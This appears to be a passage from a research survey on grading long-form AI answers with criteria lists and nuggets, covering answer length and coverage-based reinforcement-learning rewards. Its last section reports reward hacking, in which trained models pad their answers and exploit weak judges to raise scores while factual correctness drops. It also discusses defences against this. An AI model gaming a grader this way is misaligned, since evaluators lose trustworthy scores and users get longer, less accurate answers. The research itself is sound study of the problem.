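Lists written by language models have other faults. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to generate 21,400 questions and 160,000 grading criteria from survey articles in 75 academic fields. Annotators with PhD-level expertise reviewed a sample and thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in a good answer. When the model wrote criteria without seeing the survey article, the annotators flagged 11% of them as empty, unclear or wrong. Some required the response to cite papers that do not exist.

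Dorm and Vesterbacka test each answer key with three sample answers before an expert reviews it. A model writes one after reading the paper behind the question, one after reading a different valid source, and one from memory. They flag the key if the first answer covers less than 75% of it, which suggests that the key rewards one paper's phrasing, or if the answer from memory covers at least half. The second answer would be especially useful for testing a reference answer, because if a good answer based on another source scores badly, the reference is probably too narrow.

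In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) look for omissions more directly. One model writes a response that meets every existing criterion. A second model, given only the question and the response, looks for important information that is still missing, and each relevant gap becomes a new criterion. For Tarnmouth, it might flag the bridge's opening date, which a response can leave out while covering all four elements.

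They also have a model write deliberately bad responses, to find defects that the list doesn't cover. With all these steps, their lists outperformed the best competing automatic method by 9% at ranking responses the way expert-written lists do. They caution that more criteria are not always better, because each one adds cost and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Lists can also leave out valid nuggets because, as Ma and colleagues point out, nuggets often come from only the top few passages in the search results. Their system rewrites the query after each useful passage and searches again until it finds nothing new.

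### "At least two of these"

Some questions have more good answers than any reference can reasonably require. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two responses that name different dishes can be equally good. Chen and colleagues handle such questions in GAMUT with a "flexible list", a pool of valid options. A response must include enough of these options, but it doesn't have to include any particular one.

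In one example, a pool of seven dishes becomes one check in the Answer-Critical tier, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven checks in the lower Valuable tier, one for each dish. A response that names two dishes meets the main requirement, and each further dish adds a little to the score. If a pool has more than seven options, a few higher thresholds replace the individual checks so that minor items don't dominate the list.

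The table compares this with a flat list in which each dish is an element. It assumes that the question has no other checks and that the Context tier's unused weight is split between the other two tiers in proportion to their weights.

| Dishes named in the response | Each dish is an element | Flexible list |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the pool | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2/7 = 76% |
| All seven | 7 ÷ 7 = 100% | 100% |
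| Two suitable dishes outside the pool | 0% | 0% |

The flexible list makes the first response's score much fairer, but it doesn't help the third. A good dish that the author didn't think of still earns no credit, so the pool needs to be as complete as possible.

### Order, causes and patterns

A flat list also loses the connections between facts. A model's recipe can cover every element of the reference answer and still put the steps in the wrong order. GAMUT has three kinds of item for such cases.

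A *process* item has one check for each required step and one for the order of those steps. If some steps are optional, those steps and the order of the full sequence are checked one tier lower. A *relationship* item has one check for the thing the subject is connected to or compared with, and one for each aspect of the connection. A *meta-insight* is a single check for a pattern that no individual fact expresses. For example, cooks may make a dish with several different meats, but always with some kind of red meat. A response could name three of the meats without stating the pattern.

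These items still produce simple checks that a judge can mark one at a time, but an order check may have little influence on the score. A typical process in GAMUT has four steps. If a response includes all four in the wrong order and the judge marks the order check "missing", the response still meets four of the five checks and scores 80% on them. If the judge marks it "contradicted", GAMUT's penalty lowers that score to 33%.

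A flat list would be wrong for somewhere between 86% and 98% of the questions in Chen and colleagues' study, so their figure of 98% is slightly overstated. They count every question that needs something beyond isolated facts, including those with a "strict list", where the response must name every item. GAMUT turns a strict list into one check per item, just as a flat list would. The lower bound is 86% because flexible lists alone appear in that share of questions. Processes appear in 17%, meta-insights in 13% and relationships in 6%. The study does not compare structured and flat scores with people's judgments, so it is unclear how much the extra structure improves the grading.

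A grader without GAMUT's item types can get some of the same benefit by writing a connection as its own element. For example, a response that mentions the new bridge and the ferry's closure but does not connect them would not cover the element "The new bridge was one reason the ferry closed."

### Uncertainty, clarity and usefulness

Suppose a response reads, "I don't know why the ferry closed, but the council's minutes for 2019 should explain it." It gets no credit for the reason, the same as a response that ignores the question. Someone who needed the answer would find the first response more helpful, and would certainly prefer it to one that blamed the closure on an invented collision.

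A reference answer can include some kinds of uncertainty. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's question about frailty, the third required claim is that frailer patients already had higher scores for conventional stroke risk, so frailty may not explain all of their additional strokes. An answer must include this caveat to get full coverage. Such elements seem uncommon, as only 2.7% of the criteria in ResearchQA are about limitations. The system with the highest coverage, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, did not fully cover 52% of these limitation criteria. But a reference answer can't specify how unsure a particular model should be about its own knowledge.

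Clarity and usefulness need a separate judgment. Yifei and colleagues combined such a judgment with coverage to predict which of two answers experts would prefer. A model compared the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. Each answer received four points for every comparison it won, plus up to four for each criterion it covered. The combined score agreed with the experts' choices 74% of the time, only slightly more than the 71% for the comparisons alone. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time.

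Supporters of nugget methods see the methods' narrowness as an advantage. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* argues that each nugget is explicit, that a person can check it independently, and that people can trace a disagreement about a score to a particular piece of information.

The main procedures also don't use coverage as a complete grade, and they leave precision, citations and faithfulness to the source to separate checks. The blind spots are most harmful when someone uses the coverage score without those checks.

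### Longer answers

A response that includes more is more likely to contain the elements on a list, so Yifei and colleagues told the systems in ResearchQA to write about 250 words. They then removed this instruction for 225 questions, three from each field. The table shows four of the seven systems they tested this way.

| System | Words with the limit | Words without it | Coverage with the limit | Coverage without it |
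|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Deep Research | 267 | 1,431 | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 268 | 595 | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 330 | 483 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 269 | 241 | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words, then levelled off. Sonar Deep Research needed more than 1,100 extra words to gain nine points. The highest score went to answers about five times as long as experts' answers on similar topics, which averaged 289 words in another dataset.

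Some of this gain is real, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But extra words raise the score only if they cover criteria on the list. Even with the limit in place, one version of OpenScholar, a system for answering scientific questions, wrote 789 words on average and covered only 59% of the criteria.

The limit didn't change the order of the four systems in the table, but it greatly changed the gaps between them. Sonar Deep Research led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points with the limit and by 18 points without it. Much of the 18-point gap reflects how much each system writes when it isn't told to be brief.

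Word limits also cause problems. Systems don't follow them equally well, as OpenScholar's 789 words show, and one that ignores the limit may gain an advantage. A fixed limit can also be too tight for a broad question, so the score partly depends on how well a system chooses what to leave out. ResearchQA has about 7.5 criteria per question, so 250 words allow about 33 words for each. GAMUT averages about 15 checks, so the same limit would allow only 16 words for each.

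A sensible compromise is to base the length limit on the length of the reference answer, enforce it, and report the average word count next to the coverage score. To measure how much a system can cover when length doesn't matter, the grader can drop the limit but should still report the word count.

### Coverage as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a judge gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. When the reward is coverage, padding is an obvious way to do this.

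In 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed using nuggets as rewards. They argue that the method resists hacking because finding the right information is what a search system is supposed to do. They also trained a small judge to check the nuggets quickly. They tested its accuracy, but not whether a model trained on its verdicts would learn to exploit them.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage as a reward more directly. For each question, two language models independently listed the points a good answer should include, and a third merged the lists. The reward was the share of required points covered, and optional points counted only once a response had covered all the required ones. The paper compared this reward with one for avoiding unsupported statements and with combinations of the two. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

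| Reward | Coverage | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.9% | 21.4% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 33.4% | 41.2% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 54.6% | 9.7% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and overall preference | 49.9% | 27.3% | 24.9 |

Rewarding coverage alone produced the most complete answers, but they were more than twice as long and rarely free of unsupported statements. Rewarding support alone had the opposite effect, as the model learned to include less in its answers. The combined reward gave half of its weight to support, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. It was the only reward that improved both support and performance on unrelated tasks for Qwen3-4B and a second model with 8 billion parameters.

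On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a document with each question, training on coverage alone raised coverage from 60% to 85% and tripled the number of factual sentences, but the share of fully supported answers fell from 44% to 25%. The individual sentences probably did not become less reliable. A single unsupported sentence disqualifies a whole answer, so if each sentence had been exactly as reliable as before and errors were independent, tripling the length would have reduced the share to 0.44³, or about 9%.

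Coverage rewards can also improve a model's results on other tests. In the same study, the coverage-only version of Qwen3-4B won 38% of its creative-writing comparisons against a fixed competitor, up from 21% before training. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took key points from stronger models' answers, used them to make vague questions more specific, and then wrote criteria for the new questions. Training on the new questions and criteria raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of response quality, from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with criteria for the original questions lowered it to 68.6.

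The rewritten questions often specify a length, such as two or three sentences, to discourage padding. In a separate test on shopping advice, criteria written for each question made the responses more helpful but led the model to recommend the same product twice and invent product numbers. Adding general criteria for every question largely solved these problems.

The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using lists of criteria that a judge marked as met or unmet, and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the model had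 much less to exploit, and the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even with the better judge, the criteria missed a problem with the trained model. When the three stronger models judged the medical answers with the criteria, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions, but without the criteria they preferred the original on 78.4%. Average response length had nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The table shows the three models' ratings without the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7.

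| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the lists is the cause. About 90% of the total weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. A coverage score is an extreme case because all of its weight is for inclusion. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more balanced, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller drop fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not train the same model on a rebalanced list.

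The rating instructions probably exaggerated the decline. The judges were told to prefer a short, fully accurate response to a longer one with several errors, and to rate factual correctness by the number of errors. A response three times as long would therefore get a lower mark even if the same share of its claims were wrong. Responses that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. As on FACTS Grounding, the extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra length.

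*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of exploitation in trained models tested on ResearchQA. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the responses every 20 training steps. Under Claude's grading, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose to 67.5% after about 200 steps and then fell to about 46% by step 600, while its score on the training criteria stayed close to the maximum.

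Their defence is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on the same trick always being rewarded. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. This raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak. Stopping near step 200 would have been better than training to the end with this defence, but it requires occasional checks by a stronger judge.

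Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose when to stop training without scores from stronger models. They have the model write responses while it can see the criteria, then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without the criteria. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score.

Other defences change the reward itself. *LongRLVR* (2026) trains models to pick out useful passages from a long text. Rewarding recall alone would encourage a model to select every passage, so the reward combines recall with precision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses kept getting longer without a length penalty, but their length stayed stable with one. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair faulty criteria before training begins, and a developer could combine it with any of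 these methods.

Evidence on rewards based strictly on a reference answer is still limited. Most of these studies also reward style, safety or other qualities. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, for example, criteria about including facts had 71% of the weight. The trained models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and other language models judged most of the results. Still, in the studies that measured length, rewarding inclusion without penalising errors or length produced much longer answers. Of the remedies tested, rewarding support as well as coverage worked best.
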